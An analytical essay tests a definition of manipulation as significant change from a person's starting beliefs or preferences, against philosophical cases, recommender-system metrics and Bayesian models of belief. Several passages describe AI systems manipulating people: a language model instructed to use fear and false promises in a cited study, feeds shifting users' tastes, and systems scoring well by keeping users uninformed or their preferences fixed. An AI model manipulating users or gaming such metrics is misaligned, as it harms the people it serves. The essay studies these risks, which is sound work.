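# Defining manipulation relative to a person's prior beliefs and preferences

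## What manipulation means, and six cases to test a definition

Manipulation is a way of getting people to believe, want or do something by means other than honest argument or open force. The word usually implies blame. Philosophers, lawyers and, more recently, people who study recommendation feeds and chatbots have tried to define it but have not agreed. One seemingly simple proposal is that influence counts as manipulation if it leaves a person's beliefs or preferences significantly different from what they were before. To judge this proposal or any rival, we need some vocabulary and a few cases on which most people already have an opinion.

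*Influence* is any act, or any output of a computer system, that changes what someone believes, prefers or does. The term is neutral and covers both weather forecasts and bribes. A *belief* is something a person takes to be true, whether firmly or tentatively. A *preference* is a person's ranking or valuation of options, and it can differ from what the person chooses on one occasion. For example, someone who ranks sleep above television may still stay up late watching it.

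### Between persuasion and coercion

Writers on manipulation usually start by distinguishing it from rational persuasion and coercion. *Manipulation* (Todd 2013) illustrates both with two men who want money from a woman named Valerie. Rick works for a charity and gives her what he takes to be the moral reasons for donating. This is rational persuasion, because he offers reasons and leaves the decision to her. Cody tells her to choose between her money and her life. This is coercion, which leaves the victim only one option that she could sensibly take. Neither man manipulates Valerie. What Cody does is worse than most manipulation, but Valerie knows exactly what he is doing, and her reasoning is sound when she gives him the money.

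Many tactics fall between giving someone reasons and using force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. Reasons have failed to persuade her, and he is unwilling to use force. He could exaggerate the advantages of his option and play down its drawbacks, or make her feel guilty for preferring her own. The entry lists ten such tactics, including nagging and emotional blackmail. According to the entry, people could reasonably call each of them manipulation, though some disagreement about individual items is likely.

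Defining manipulation as all influence between persuasion and coercion is too broad, as Klenk (2024) explains in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the panel no argument and makes no threat, yet hardly anyone would accuse the candidate of manipulation. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet raise the same difficulty. Todd suggests two reasons why people excuse the similar case of wearing cologne on a date: the wearer exploits no special knowledge of the other person, and anyone who agrees to a date knows to expect it. Both reasons seem plausible, but the first concerns the technique and the second concerns what the target has accepted.

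People also use the word "manipulation" for changes to someone's circumstances. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, takes an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A psychiatric clinic turns a man away, so he climbs a water tower and fakes a suicide attempt. The police believe him and bring him back to the clinic. The admitting officer had heard him announce the plan, but now has no workable alternative to admitting him. Noggle calls what the man did to the police psychological manipulation, because it changed their minds, and what he did to the officer situational manipulation, because it changed only the officer's situation. He also classes gerrymandering as situational. Definitions that compare a person's beliefs and preferences with some earlier or alternative state are aimed at the psychological kind.

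### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions that are often confused. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong and why. Its example shows the difference. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an interrogator, must find it. If he plays on her guilt until she reveals the location, he has plainly manipulated her, but most people would say he did the right thing.

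Philosophers describe the moral status of such an act in two main ways. One view is that manipulation always counts against an act, and that the lives saved outweigh it here, though Irving should still have preferred a non-manipulative method if one had been available. The other view is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which lapses in a case like this and leaves nothing to regret. People who hold different views on this can still agree about which acts are manipulative.

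A definition could settle both questions by making manipulation mean "wrongful influence", but few philosophers favor this. Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that moral debate goes better when a word like "manipulation" refers to facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it. If the definition already includes wrongness, calling an act manipulative gives no further reason to condemn it.

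Manipulation also needs to be separated from harm. A surgeon who mentions a 90 per cent survival rate, but not the equivalent 10 per cent death rate, may steer a patient into the operation that is best for him. People still disagree about whether she manipulated him, which would make no sense if manipulation simply meant leaving someone worse off. A definition on which a person has been "manipulated, or harmed" when their views change therefore combines two claims, and each needs its own defence.

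### Everyday manipulation and total reprogramming

In the literature on free will, "manipulation" often means something far more drastic, in which a manipulator rewrites all or most of a person's mind by brain surgery, supernatural power or years of indoctrination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *global* manipulation, to distinguish it from the *ordinary* kind that Irving practises. Philosophers mainly use it in an argument about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything people do. They argue that if the victim of a global manipulator is not free, then nobody in a deterministic world is free either.

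The two kinds of manipulation differ in more than degree. In Todd's version of the free-will story, neuroscientists put a chip in a man's brain and produce desires in him by remote control. They manipulate him much as an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine, but it would be odd to call them manipulative people, since they have no personal dealings with him. Irving's guilt trip is thoroughly manipulative, but it may affect one decision on one evening and leave the rest of Tonya's mind unchanged. Most of Irving's tactics don't seem to change a person much, though anyone who takes the brain chip as the model case will naturally think of manipulation as a large change.

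The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held, roughly, that people act freely when they act on desires they want to have. But the neuroscientists in the chip story could install both a desire to rob a shop and a desire to have that desire. The man would then endorse what he does, but only because they made him endorse it. In ordinary cases too, a person's approval of a change is evidence about whether it was acceptable, but a skilled manipulator can fake that evidence.

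### Result, process or influencer

Most disagreement about how to define manipulation is about whether to focus on the result, the process, or the influencer. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that reads a user's purchase history and tells her she should be ashamed of the meal she ordered. We could judge this by the *result*, which is whether she now thinks differently about food or wants different things. Any definition by result needs a *baseline*, the state with which her resulting beliefs and desires are compared. We could also judge by the *process*, and consider whether shame moved her when information should have. Or we could focus on the *influencer*, and consider what the assistant (or the firm behind it) stood to gain from her reaction and whether anyone meant to produce it.

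Klenk compares choices of definition to searchlights, because each lights up some things and leaves others dark. Engineers who think manipulation is hidden influence will look for what users cannot see. If they think it includes social pressure, they will also look at messages that every user can read. Teams that define manipulation differently would probably build different products.

Defining manipulation by its result appeals to anyone who has to measure it, because intentions are hard to establish in a person and harder in a machine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on how to measure intent in an AI system, or on how much intent should count. Hiddenness is also hard to measure, because people may be mistaken about how a system influences them, and asking whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.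 But a researcher can measure a change in belief by asking people to rate the belief on a scale before and after the conversation and subtracting one number from the other.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of this sort, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after either chatting with the language model Gemini 3 Pro or, in a control group, reading a set of cards. The researchers counted how many people crossed the midpoint towards the side the model or the cards favoured, and how many moved further in a direction they already leaned. They also recorded actions, such as agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The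 control cards were one-sided too, so the comparison measures the effect of a chat relative to slanted reading, not relative to no influence at all.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process, as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, rather than by these scores. They measured the process separately by counting eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear and false promises, in the model's replies in the public policy conversations. When the researchers told the model to use such cues, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many participants they moved on public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less success.

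So the change in belief did not track the use of manipulative techniques, which makes it hard to infer manipulation from belief change. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because either persuasion or manipulation may change an opinion. The model was most effective in the investment studies, and one explanation the researchers offer is that conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details. If that is right, part of the measured effect reflects people learning something.

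### Six test cases

This section tests definitions of manipulation against six cases. The verdict on each is a guess about ordinary judgement, since there is little survey evidence. Klenk treats the everyday meaning of "manipulation" as an open question. Magda Osman and her collaborators have asked people for examples of influence on their behaviour that they didn't notice at the time. According to Queen Mary University of London's *People think marketing and political campaigns use psychology to influence their behaviours*, almost half the examples came from marketing or advertising, yet people still felt that their choices were their own. A larger survey, *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, collected personal experiences from 961 respondents in 27 countries. But both projects asked specifically about unconscious influence, so neither can show whether people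 also consider a guilt trip manipulative when the victim is aware of it.

*The news reader* has trusted a government minister for years. She reads accurate, well-documented reports that he lied, and she stops trusting him. Almost nobody would say the newspaper manipulated her. People would start to disagree about this if the editor had chosen true stories in order to mislead. As Carroll and colleagues note, one can keep somebody off a plane by talking about real crashes.

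*The therapy patient* is terrified of dogs and asks a therapist for help. After weeks of gradual exposure to dogs, the fear is gone. Most people would call this treatment, not manipulation. That verdict is a little less certain than it looks, because exposure works largely without argument, and philosophers often cite behavioural conditioning as a clear way of bypassing reason. Lay people seem to notice something similar. In Osman's experiments, participants rated behaviour in therapy as more under unconscious influence than conscious control, and behaviour in politics the other way round.

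*The steered viewer* has broad tastes when she starts using a video app. A program adjusts her feed to keep her watching, and over a year the feed shifts her tastes towards those that are easiest to satisfy. Many people would say that the feed manipulated her. Others object that manipulation requires an intention, and nobody at the company intended to change her tastes. Some philosophers call such influence only "manipulation-like".

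*The uninformed buyer* is about to buy a car she believes is safe. The seller keeps her from hearing about a safety recall, so she still believes the car is safe and buys it. Most people would say he manipulated her, though some would rather say he deceived her or merely kept quiet. Political theorists have long counted such cases as manipulation. Noggle cites Alan Ware, who in 1981 gave withholding information as an example of how a manipulator structures someone's choices, and Keith Dowding, who thinks controlling information is the form of manipulation the literature discusses most.

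*The aspiring runner* hates running and wishes he didn't. He asks a coach to help him like it, and by summer he looks forward to his runs. Few would call the coach a manipulator, and Carroll and colleagues make the same allowance for a recommender system when someone asks it to get them to learn more mathematics. People would disagree about the case if the coach had used methods the runner never agreed to, or if an advertiser had planted his wish to like running.

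*The guilt-tripped friend* has decided to stay at home and study for an exam. Her friend sulks and reproaches her until she comes to the party, though she still thinks she should have stayed in. Most people would call this manipulation, and "guilt trip" is an everyday name for it, but it could be disputed on two grounds. If her original plan had been seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it might not be manipulative. And Carroll and colleagues hold that people who are aware of an influence and do not assent to it are victims of coercion, which would make the guilt trip coercion rather than manipulation.

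## Manipulation as a significant change from the starting state

On the simplest result-based definition, an influencer manipulates someone if the influence significantly changes her beliefs or preferences. Her state just before the influence began, s₀, is the *starting-state baseline*. The change is significant if the distance between s₀ and her state at some later time, s₁, exceeds some threshold.

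### What the definition leaves open

Applying this definition requires deciding which mental states count. If only preferences count, a lie that changes someone's beliefs but not their preferences is not manipulation. If moods count too, every sad film manipulates its audience. Beliefs and preferences are also hard to separate. A reader who stops trusting a minister will probably stop wanting to vote for him. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 survey of definitions, treat the boundary as an unsolved problem.

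The baseline also needs a date. Suppose a feed shifts a viewer's tastes slightly each day, until after ninety days she cares only about something that didn't interest her at all when she joined. An auditor who compares each day only with the day before will never find a significant change, even though her tastes have changed completely since she joined. Going back too far causes the opposite problem, because most people at forty differ enormously from how they were at fifteen, and most of that difference comes from growing up rather than from manipulation.

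The definition also needs a measure of distance and a threshold above which a distance is "significant". Researchers can subtract one belief rating from another, but preferences have no natural unit. Even with ratings, the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Moving from 48 to 52 on a 100-point scale may lead someone to sign a contract, while moving from 70 to 95 may change nothing she does.

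Finally, the influence must have caused the change. Without this condition, if a woman had a baby during her first year on a video app and lost interest in travel clips, the app would count as having manipulated her. Comparing her interests before and after doesn't show how much of the change the app caused. Carroll and colleagues discuss the starting state alongside a definition of harm by Jonathan Richens and his co-authors, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The starting state then serves as an estimate of how the person would have been without the influence, and it is a good estimate only if they would otherwise have stayed the same.

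### Who has used it

Carroll and colleagues state the definition most bluntly, as critics of it. They attribute to *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) the view that manipulation is "any significant change in preference", and they object that this conflates manipulation with influence. The phrase does not appear in that paper. Zhu, Qin and colleagues study recommender systems, which are programs that choose what to show each user. They use "manipulation" for exploiting people's psychological weaknesses to get more clicks, and they say it happens when users act against their initial preferences. In their conclusions, they describe a shift in preferences as an effect of manipulative recommendations. Carroll and colleagues' reading is still understandable, because one of the paper's two measures of manipulation is the distance between a user's present and initial preferences.

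They call this measure Preference Shift. The researchers rank the items a user would be most likely to click on if she saw each one alone, once before the first recommendation and again after each round. They then compare the two lists, giving most weight to agreement near the top. A score of 0 means the lists are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. The paper gives no score at which a shift becomes significant.

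A threshold for significant change would be hard to pick. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues invented users with tastes across ten topics and ran two recommenders on them for twenty rounds. One always followed the users' initial interests and produced a shift of 0.0024. The other planned ahead to collect more clicks and produced a shift of 0.0203. Both numbers are small partly because only tastes for the topics on display could change. In another experiment, which used a simulated user trained on records from NetEase's games, the recommender that followed initial preferences produced a shift of 0.6495, and one trained purely to maximise clicks produced 0.7736.

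So users shifted about thirty times as much under the recommender that followed their original tastes in the second simulation as they did under the one that deliberately planned for clicks in the first. No single threshold would give sensible answers in both. The gap between two recommenders in the same simulation seems much more informative than either raw score. In one of their charts, Zhu and colleagues subtract the score of the recommender that follows initial preferences from all the others. They say they did this for presentation, but the resulting scores measure how much further users moved than they did under that recommender, rather than how far they moved in total.

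A researcher can measure shifts in people's beliefs without defining manipulation by those shifts. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, plots changes in political belief for five simulated recommenders, including one he labels "no manipulation". But he describes explicit manipulation as tailoring people's beliefs towards a certain end, which depends on the designer's goal.

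### A formula for distance from initial preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted a way to check a recommender before anyone releases it. They did not try to define bad changes. They listed some changes they were willing to trust, which they called "safe shifts", and measured how far a recommender's effects departed from these. Their first candidate for a safe shift was no change at all, a proposal they describe as "very crude". With initial preferences as the baseline, their formula is:

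D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · u₀]

Here u₀ is the user's preferences at the start, uₜ is her preferences at step t, and xₜ is the item she chooses at that step, each written as a list of numbers. The dot multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. E is an average over the items she might choose, and Σₜ adds up the steps. D is therefore how much more, in total, she values her choices than she would have with her starting preferences.

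For the steered viewer, the first number in each pair represents documentaries and the second represents football clips. She starts at u₀ = (1, 0), caring only for documentaries. A year later her preferences are (0.6, 0.8), and she picks an item that is also (0.6, 0.8). Its value to her now is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Under her original preferences, its value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The difference is 0.4, so ten such choices bring D to 4.

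A second viewer might start with the same tastes. Her new colleagues talk about little except football, so she asks the app to help her get into it, and it does. Her preferences also end up at (0.6, 0.8), she picks the same items, and her D is also 0.4 per step, because the formula doesn't account for her request.

The choice of measure also matters. Suppose a viewer goes from caring only about documentaries (1, 0) to caring only about football (0, 1), and she picks a documentary about football (0.71, 0.71). It is worth 0.71 to her now and would have been worth the same before, so D is 0 even though her preferences have changed completely. The straight-line distance between her old and new preferences is 1.41, compared with only 0.89 for the steered viewer, so the two measures rank the two changes in opposite orders. D can also be negative. If she clicks on a pure documentary, that step contributes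 −1.

Carroll and colleagues chose this formula deliberately, to check whether the things people pick under a recommender would also be good according to the safe preferences, and they say that other measures could easily replace it. The football documentary passes that check. But a definition based on significant change has to measure how far someone has moved, which is different from whether her choices would have pleased her earlier self.

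### The case for the starting state

Despite these gaps, there are decent reasons to use the starting state. The person's starting preferences predate the influence, so the influencer can't have shaped the standard we judge him by. The engagement scores companies usually use ignore changes in preference, so detecting those changes requires another measure. Comparing two states doesn't require a theory of good reasoning, which philosophers have long disputed. And if we treat a significant change as a warning sign rather than proof of manipulation, we can tolerate some false alarms.

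The point about engagement is the best supported. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, provided she stayed engaged. For the steered viewer, a documentary was worth 1 at the start and the football-heavy item is worth 1 a year later, so the engagement score does not reflect the change in her preferences.

Zhu and colleagues found something similar in a simulation based on records of web searches. Ordering results to get as many clicks as possible, rather than by users' initial preferences, raised the click rate by 18 per cent, from 0.196 to 0.232, but reduced the share of clicks that went to users' initial favourites from 84 to 55 per cent. Someone who looked only at the click rate would have seen an improvement and missed this shift. These results are a good reason to give changes in preference some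 weight, but they don't show that the weight should always be negative, or that the starting state is the right comparison.

The claim that earlier preferences are untouched is shakier, because it holds only if the baseline predates the influencer's first contact with the person. Existing users of a platform have already spent time with its previous recommenders, and Carroll and colleagues warn that these users' preferences may have drifted to extremes before anyone starts measuring. To address this, they train a model to infer people's initial preferences from their later choices. That might help, but the baseline is then an estimate that depends on assumptions about how people's choices reflect what they want.

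Even a baseline from before first contact is free only of *this* influencer. Imagine a man who has spent years on a conspiracy forum. His sister sits down with him, goes through the documents, and talks him out of it. Measured from the start of their conversation, she has changed his beliefs a great deal, so by this definition she has manipulated him. The definition also protects the forum's work, because whoever gets to someone first sets the baseline for everybody who comes later. We could move the baseline back to before he found the forum, but the same question arises about whatever shaped him then, and if we keep going we arrive at a small child with hardly any political beliefs. (Whether even an unmanipulated earlier self should have authority over a later one is a further problem.)

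This definition doesn't need a theory of good reasoning, which is convenient for engineers, but somebody still has to use judgement to choose the states, the date, the distance and the threshold. In the football documentary example, the choice of distance alone can reverse the result. Distance also cannot distinguish the news reader, who stops trusting a minister because of accurate reports, from a neighbour who stops trusting him because of forged ones. Both start with the same belief and change to the same new one, so any measure of distance gives them the same score. To tell them apart, we have to look at how each of them got from one belief to the other.

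Carroll and colleagues openly accept that their approach will penalise some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete. It would be reasonable to accept these false alarms if they were rare and easy to check, but this baseline could produce a great many. In the NetEase simulation, any alarm threshold below 0.65 would have flagged the recommender that simply followed people's initial preferences. Accepting false alarms also doesn't prevent the approach from missing cases of manipulation.

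### Manipulation, harm, or a reason to investigate

People who compare someone with her starting state may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that a significant change *is* manipulation. Another is that a significant change is harm, whether or not anyone is to blame. The weakest is that a significant change is a reason to investigate.

The six test cases count heavily against the claim about manipulation:

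| Case | Significant change from the starting state? | Most people's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| News reader | Yes | Not manipulation |
| Therapy patient | Yes | Not manipulation |
| Steered viewer | Yes | Manipulation, though disputed |
| Uninformed buyer | No | Manipulation |
| Aspiring runner | Yes | Not manipulation |
| Guilt-tripped friend | No | Manipulation |

The definition agrees with ordinary judgement in only one of the six cases, the steered viewer, and that is where people's verdicts are least settled. Because the cases are meant to test definitions and are not a random sample of influence, this result doesn't show how often the definition is wrong in general. But the definition both counts acceptable influence as manipulation and misses real manipulation, so moving the threshold can't fix it. If the feed changed the viewer as much as the therapist and the coach changed their clients,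 a threshold high enough to exclude the therapist and the coach would also exclude the feed. And no threshold above zero will catch manipulation that leaves a person's beliefs and preferences unchanged.

The therapy patient is also a problem for the claim about harm. He has lost a phobia he wanted to lose, and it would be strange to say that this harmed him. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes, such as becoming better informed, are good for them. Distance from the starting state also doesn't capture the direction of a change. Curing someone's fear of dogs and giving him one are changes of the same size, so if size alone made a change harmful, the two would be equally bad. To say which is harmful, we need a view about what is good for him, and the starting state doesn't provide one.

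A large change from the starting state is still at least a reason to investigate, for example when thousands of people's tastes move a long way after a company changes its recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2022) likewise treat a large departure from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate, though they go further and suggest training recommenders to avoid such departures. Investigators would want to know whether the users had asked for the change, whether the material was true, and whether their tastes would have moved anyway. The answers determine whether it was manipulation, so on this reading comparison with the starting state is a screening test and not a definition. I think that is the right role for it, but I have a large reservation, which is that a screening test should not benefit the people it is meant to catch.

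### Manipulation that leaves people as they were

A penalty on change does create that risk. Suppose a system's score is the value of the chosen item to the user, minus D. If the system shows the steered viewer only documentaries, her preferences stay at (1, 0), each item is worth 1 to her, D is 0, and the system scores 1 per step. If it introduces her to football and she comes to like it, each item is still worth 1 to her, but D is 0.4 and the score falls to 0.6. The system therefore scores higher by keeping football from her, even if she would have loved it. Her present tastes don't affect the score, because 0.6 is what the item would have been worth to her earlier self.

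Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that blindly optimising for closeness to initial preferences would produce a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences static, which they say nobody should want. In training, they therefore gave initial preferences only a third of the weight and split the rest between present preferences and an estimate of how preferences would have shifted without the recommender. This mixture, which they describe as hedging their bets, weakens but does not remove the reward for keeping people's preferences unchanged.

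Some companies might want to keep their customers' tastes fixed because predictable customers are easier to sell to. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) investigates whether Amazon's book recommendations have made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences. It measures this difficulty as "Barrier-to-Exit" and treats a rising barrier as a form of preference manipulation. Outsiders can see only a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's system uses, so it is hard to establish whether the barrier has risen. But if a recommender did keep readers in the genre they started with, a starting-state test would give it an excellent score, and the score would improve as it became harder for readers to leave that genre.

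The uninformed buyer is a simpler example. The seller hid the recall notice, which left her beliefs and preferences as they were, so the distance between her starting and final states is zero on any measure. A defender of the definition might reply that the seller did change something, because she would have learned of the recall if he hadn't interfered. That seems right, but it compares her with how she would have been, so it no longer uses the starting state as the baseline.

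The definition also doesn't cover the guilt-tripped friend, but for a different reason. She acted differently without changing her judgement. We could count her guilt as a changed state, but it may be gone by morning, and a definition that includes brief feelings would also count the sad film as manipulation.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a case with the same structure. Their simulated travellers chose between a fast, expensive trip, which they liked best, and a slow, cheap one. The list also included a decoy, slower and more expensive than the cheap trip, to make the cheap trip look good. When the researchers moved the favourite from first place to last, below the cheap trip and the decoy, its chance of a click fell from 0.38 to 0.19, while the overall click rate rose slightly, from 0.256 to 0.264. Much of the favourite's drop came from its position, since moving it to last place in a list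 without a decoy cut its chance of a click from 0.36 to 0.17. The overall click rate rose only in the list with the decoy. The travellers' underlying preferences did not change in either list.

A Preference Shift score would miss this, which is presumably why Zhu and colleagues also measure choices. Their choice measure compares a list of recommendations with one ordered by the user's initial preferences. It rises when a smaller share of clicks goes to her initial favourites or when she clicks more overall. The baseline is still her starting state, but the measure compares it with what she does rather than what she later wants.

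If we extended the definition to cover influence that gets people to act against their initial preferences, it would include the decoy and the guilt trip. But it would also include the robber who takes Valerie's money, which is coercion, and an employer who offers overtime pay to someone who would rather spend Saturday at home, which is usually ordinary employment. It would still miss the uninformed buyer, because she wanted from the start to buy a car she believed was safe.

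## Changes of belief and new information

Comparing people with how they started works especially badly for beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to change when people learn something. The news reader stops trusting the minister because she now knows more about him. Probability theory can be used to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change someone's beliefs. More informative sources will change her beliefs more on average, so a definition based on the size of the change would tend to rate the best sources as the most manipulative.

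### How far evidence should move someone

*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain heater is unsafe. This is her *prior*, the probability she gives the claim before seeing the evidence. A consumer group tests heaters and issues a warning for 90 per cent of the unsafe ones, but also for 10 per cent of the safe ones. The shopper knows both rates.

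Out of 1,000 heaters like this one, 100 would be unsafe, and 90 of those would get a warning. Of the 900 safe heaters, another 90 would get one. Half of the 180 heaters with warnings are therefore unsafe. If she sees a warning, her *posterior*, the probability she gives the claim after the evidence, should be 0.5. Only 10 of the 820 heaters without a warning are unsafe, so if no warning appears her posterior should fall to about 0.012. As a formula, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

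P(unsafe | warning) = P(warning | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ P(warning) = 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5

A common measure of the distance between her old and new beliefs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible answer x, we divide the new probability by the old one, take the logarithm, and multiply by the new probability. Then we add up the results:

KL = Σₓ P(x | e) log₂ [P(x | e) ÷ P(x)]

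Here e is the evidence she saw, and the change in her beliefs is measured in bits. A warning changes her beliefs by 0.737 bits, and the absence of a warning changes them by 0.096 bits. A warning has an 18 per cent chance of appearing, so before she looks, she should expect a change of 0.18 × 0.737 + 0.82 × 0.096, or about 0.21 bits.

For a Bayesian, this expected change is also the *mutual information* between the warning and whether the heater is safe, which is the usual measure of how informative a source is. Mutual information is the average of log₂ [P(x, e) ÷ (P(x)P(e))] over every combination of answer and evidence. Because P(x, e) equals P(e) × P(x | e), the P(e) cancels, leaving the KL divergence averaged over the evidence she might see.

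Penalizing belief change therefore penalizes giving people information. If the group issued warnings at random and the shopper knew it, the expected change would be zero. With a perfect test it would be 0.47 bits, more than twice the figure for the real test. The absolute difference between prior and posterior has much the same problem, averaging 0.144 for the real test and 0.18 for the perfect one. If a company trained a chatbot to keep either measure low, the chatbot would score best by telling people nothing new.

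A large change on one occasion is not a sign of abuse either. The largest change in the example, 3.3 bits, happens when a perfect test correctly finds the heater unsafe.

### Predictable drift

A defender of result-based definitions could accept all this and look only for changes that learning can't explain. One candidate is predictable drift, because a Bayesian's expected posterior equals her prior. The shopper has an 18 per cent chance of ending at 0.5 and an 82 per cent chance of ending at about 0.012, which averages to 0.1, where she began. If she expected to be more worried tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more worried today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and *Divisible Updating*, a paper on alternative rules for revising beliefs, lists the martingale property among the useful features of the Bayesian rule.

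Checking for drift would catch some real abuses. Suppose a rival manufacturer pays the consumer group to issue warnings for half of all safe heaters, while shoppers still trust the published error rates. Warnings would appear on 540 heaters in every 1,000, and shoppers' average belief that a heater is unsafe would rise from 0.1 to about 0.28, a change that honest testing, read correctly, could not produce.

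Other people's expectations about the shopper's belief also matter. An engineer who already knows that the heater is unsafe can work out that a warning has a 90 per cent chance of appearing, so he expects her probability that it is unsafe to end at about 0.45. If he knows it is safe, he expects her probability to end at about 0.06. Either way, he can rightly predict which direction her belief will move because he knows something she doesn't. Doctors and teachers are ordinarily in this position, so an outsider who sees a whole geography class move the same way on a question can't conclude from this that the teacher is manipulating them.

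To use drift as evidence, the outsider would need a long list of questions on which the students' starting beliefs were well calibrated. For example, about one in ten of the things they thought 10 per cent likely would have to be true. People who share a misconception are not calibrated about it, and any good source will move them all in the same direction.

Drift can also come from the listener. *Divisible Updating* describes people who systematically overreact or underreact to evidence. Their stated beliefs are not a martingale, though under certain conditions they still reach the truth. An absence of drift is also weak evidence of honesty. If the consumer group closed its laboratory and issued warnings for 18 per cent of heaters at random, trusting shoppers would end at 0.5 and 0.012 as often as before, and their average belief would still be 0.1. We could discover the fraud only by checking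 the heaters, because one in ten of those with warnings would be unsafe, while shoppers had good reason to expect one in two.

### Excess movement

Another possible sign is belief that jumps around without settling. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed that a Bayesian's belief movement must equal her reduction in uncertainty on average. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability she assigns to the claim. It is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when she is certain either way.

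The shopper's expected movement is 0.18 × 0.4² + 0.82 × 0.088², or about 0.035. Her uncertainty falls on average from 0.09 to 0.055, which is also a reduction of 0.035.

Suppose instead that a feed alternates frightening and reassuring posts about heaters, and moves her belief from 0.1 to 0.5 and back, twice. Her movement adds up to 0.64, but her uncertainty has not fallen. This could happen to a Bayesian once through bad luck, but it shouldn't keep happening. A long record of such swings would be a good reason to examine the feed, or how she reads it.

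The comparison can be very misleading when applied to a single change of mind. Suppose the news reader had thought there was a 0.1 probability that the minister had lied, and the reports made her practically certain of it. Her movement is 0.81, while her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09. By this measure she seems to have changed her mind far too much, though she did nothing wrong. The two quantities match only when averaged over many suspicions like hers, nine out of ten of which would prove unfounded and take her belief from 0.1 to 0.

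Excess movement can occur without a manipulator. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who reads many slightly relevant posts might therefore show excess movement even if every post were honest and nobody had chosen them for her. This check would also fail to detect the seller who hid the recall, because the uninformed buyer's beliefs don't move or become more certain.

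### Steering a listener who makes no mistakes

Both checks look for errors in how someone updates, but one can steer a person who makes no errors by choosing what evidence she gets. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor wants a conviction either way. Both initially think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how he chose to investigate.

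Without an investigation, the judge would always acquit, because innocence is more likely than guilt. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three out of every seven innocent people.

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones would then face an incriminating result. When the judge sees such a result, she correctly puts the probability of guilt at 0.5. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she convicts. The prosecutor therefore gets convictions in 60 per cent of cases, although only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

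The judge's average belief is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, so there is no drift. Her expected movement and her expected gain in certainty are both 0.06, so there is no excess movement. The prosecutor's investigation also changes her beliefs less than a perfect one would (an average of 0.28 bits rather than 0.88), so a rule against large changes would favour the prosecutor's.

It is hard to say whether the prosecutor has manipulated the judge. He told her nothing false, she knew how he had selected the evidence, and she drew the correct inference from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this persuasion. Her decisions are also no less accurate than if she had acquitted everyone, since she is right in 70 cases out of 100 either way.

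The investigation has not made the judge any better at reaching the right verdict, even though she now has evidence about every defendant. Only the prosecutor benefits, and 30 innocent people in every 100 defendants are worse off. Political theorists who count control over information as manipulation would probably consider the prosecutor manipulative.

Whether the prosecutor has manipulated the judge depends largely on whether she knows how he chose the tests. Suppose she wrongly believes that his investigation is perfect. She then treats every incriminating result as proof, and her average belief rises from 0.3 to 0.6. This is drift, and far more people would call it manipulation. Carroll and colleagues' example of keeping somebody off a plane by talking about real crashes is similar, because the stories are true and the listener doesn't allow for how the speaker picked them. When the judge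 does know, it is more plausible that the prosecutor has used his power over the investigation unfairly than that he has manipulated her, and the remedy would be to let somebody else order the tests.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Experiments on chatbot persuasion usually compare how far people move on a 0–100 scale with how far a control group moves after chatting about something neutral, so it is reasonable to say that the conversation caused the difference.

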